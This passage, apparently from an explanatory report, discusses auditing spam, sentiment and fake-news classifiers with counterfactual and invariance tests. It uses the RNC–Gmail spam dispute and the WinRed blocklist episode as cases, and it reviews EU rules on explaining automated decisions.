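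One piece of evidence in the lawsuit closely resembled a counterfactual explanation. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the RNC sent two versions of an e-mail that differed only in their links, which led to variants of its donation page. One version reached inboxes at the normal rate and the other went almost entirely to spam. At a hearing, the judge reasoned that if Google was discriminating, both versions should have gone to spam, as Courthouse News' *Federal judge leans toward dismissing RNC suit against Google* reports.

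The test suggests that the link made the difference, though the two versions also went to different groups of users. The judge's inference goes a little further than the test supports. If a filter added a small penalty to all Republican mail, an e-mail with a trusted link could still get through while one with a suspicious link didn't. The test shows that the sender's party wasn't enough on its own to send an e-mail to spam, but not whether party had any effect.

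### Why editing the words couldn't settle the dispute

The classifiers in earlier sections received a text and nothing else. A deployed filter also weighs who sent the message and how people have treated that sender's mail. As a simplified example, suppose a filter adds up three numbers

$$\text{score} = t + s + u$$

and marks a message as spam if the score is zero or more. The wording contributes $t$, which can be anything from −2 to 2, the sender's reputation contributes $s$, and users' past actions contribute $u$.

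If $s + u = 3$, the score is at least 1 however the sender rewrites the message, so a search over words finds no counterfactual. If $s + u = -3$, no wording would get the message marked as spam. If $s + u = 0.5$, many small edits change the label, and each seems to show that the edited word matters. The filter weighs words the same way in all three cases. An auditor who tested only the third sender would overestimate how much wording matters for the other two.

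The auditor may not be able to recreate the original case. Authentication is meant to stop other people from sending mail in a campaign's name, so an auditor who copies a campaign's e-mail has to send it from a different address with a different reputation. The auditor should first send the copy unchanged. If it reaches the inbox, the text alone wasn't enough to get the original marked as spam, and edits to the copy can't explain why the original was marked.

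Wording can also affect later messages through the sender's reputation. If alarming subject lines lead more people to report a campaign, the filter may become more likely to mark all its e-mails as spam, including a polite reminder to vote. Editing the reminder wouldn't reveal the cause. Only the campaign could test this properly. It would send differently worded e-mails to two random groups from separate domains for some weeks, then send both groups the same final message and compare how the filter handles it.

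Small differences in how often users report e-mails as spam may matter. Courthouse News reports that Google's lawyer told the court a spam rate of 0.1% was high for a bulk sender, and that Google put the RNC's rate at between 0.14% and 0.3%. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026), the RNC maintained that Google's own data showed it was within the suggested limits. These rates amount to one to three reports per thousand e-mails, and an auditor cannot tell what effect they had by changing a single text.

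### Fundraising links and blocklists

The dispute resumed in 2025 over links to WinRed, the platform that Republican campaigns use to collect donations. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent Google's parent company a letter titled *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025). He cited press reports that Gmail had flagged Republican fundraising e-mails as dangerous but not similar Democratic ones, and warned that partisan filtering could break the law. The letter didn't open an investigation, as Axios' *Scoop* (2025) points out. Google answered that its filters "apply equally" whatever the sender's ideology, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with "partisan" spam filters*.

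Companies that track spam had a different explanation. They run spamtraps, e-mail addresses that nobody uses to sign up for anything, so mail that reaches them suggests that the sender bought or scraped its address list. Two of these companies told Krebs on Security (2025) that WinRed's e-mails hit their spamtraps far more often than those of ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent. One of them, SURBL, publishes a blocklist of suspicious domains, and its chief executive said that WinRed's reputation had suffered because of where its mail went, regardless of what it said. Krebs on Security wrongly attributes the 2020 audit to political consultants, but its account of the spamtraps comes directly from the people who run them, who have an interest in defending their lists.

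Suppose an auditor replaced the WinRed link in a Republican e-mail with an ActBlue link and Gmail's warning disappeared. The counterfactual would be valid, but it would not show whether the filter penalised Republican fundraising or relied on a blocklist, because either filter would produce it. To tell them apart, the auditor could put a new donation address with no history into the Republican e-mail, and look for e-mails from Democratic campaigns whose links were on a blocklist. A filter that relies on the blocklist should flag the Democratic e-mails and let the Republican one through.

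A change at SURBL could have provided similar evidence. emailexpert's *The Reputation Service That Got Caught in Political Crossfire* reports that SURBL removed WinRed from its blocklist on 20 August 2025 and that Google announced it had stopped using SURBL. WinRed's party affiliation did not change. If campaigns recorded whether their e-mails reached the inbox or the spam folder, a sharp improvement once the listing no longer affected filtering would suggest that the blocklist had caused much of the problem, although political pressure on Google grew at about the same time.

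Google has since offered campaigns a way around the filter. *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that, under a policy due to take effect on 8 September 2026, political senders that pass identity checks can deliver mail to personal Gmail inboxes as long as users mark no more than 0.3% of it as spam over 14 days. Google ended a similar scheme in early 2023. For campaigns that join, the wording of an e-mail should matter even less than before, except when it prompts users to mark the e-mail as spam.

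### Edits that the auditor chooses in advance

Auditors have more control over a commercial sentiment service, because they can send it any text and get a label back. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues tested services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon this way in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced a collection of tests called CheckList. In an invariance test, the auditor edits the text in a way that shouldn't matter and counts how often the output changes. In a directional test, the auditor makes an edit that should push the output one way, such as adding an angry sentence, and counts how often the output moves the other way.

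When Ribeiro and colleagues changed only the place names in tweets about airlines, Google's service labelled about a fifth of the tweets differently. That figure is probably out of date, since the study is six years old and providers update these services, but auditors can still use the method on any service that returns labels.

A counterfactual generator searches for any small edit that changes the label, while an invariance test measures how often one particular edit changes it. Suppose changing a country's name alters the label of 10 reviews out of 500. A generator might find counterfactuals for nearly all 500 without changing a country's name, because it finds sooner that replacing "good" with "bad" works. An invariance test would put the rate at 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 4%. This rate estimates the classifier's sensitivity to country names, at least for reviews like those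 in the sample.

Auditors should still compare the result with the effect of other harmless changes. If changing the country alters 2% of labels and changing the weekday does too, the service is slightly unstable and has no particular problem with countries. They should also check which way the labels change. Five changes from positive to negative and five the other way would suggest noise, whereas ten in the same direction would be good evidence of unequal treatment. Auditors can test only the changes they think of, so a generator's unexpected edits can give them useful new tests.

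An auditor could test a fake-news classifier in the same way, by keeping an article's text and changing the publisher's name. But if a social media platform runs the classifier internally, outsiders may see only that a post has a label or reaches fewer people. Reach also depends on who shares the post and when, so the auditor would have the same difficulty as with campaign e-mail.

### Legal duties to explain

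Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to some automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The ruling closest to the subject of counterfactuals is the EU Court of Justice's February 2025 judgment in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

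The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the responsible authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

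The words "actually applied" set a higher standard than validity. A lender could truthfully say that an applicant would have passed with twice the income, even if a recent change of address had lowered the score. A court that took the wording seriously would probably also want to know about the address. The right covers automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, so few spam verdicts or sentiment labels would qualify.

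Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act is more relevant to fake news. It requires a hosting service, such as a social media platform, to give a user a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their post as illegal or contrary to its terms. The statement must include the facts relied on, the rule the post broke and any use of automated means. The article does not require the platform to say which words led a classifier to flag the post, or what edit would have changed the result.

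The article exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, so a platform does not have to give ordinary spammers its reasons. It also protects only users of the service, and a campaign that sends mail to Gmail users might not count as one. The RNC had much the same problem in California.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, including recruitment and credit scoring. Spam filtering, review sentiment and fake-news detection aren't on the list, though a text classifier that sorts job applications would be covered. The organisation that used the system provides the explanation to the person affected. Because the explanation concerns that person's case, an auditor would learn little from it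 about how the classifier treats applicants in general.
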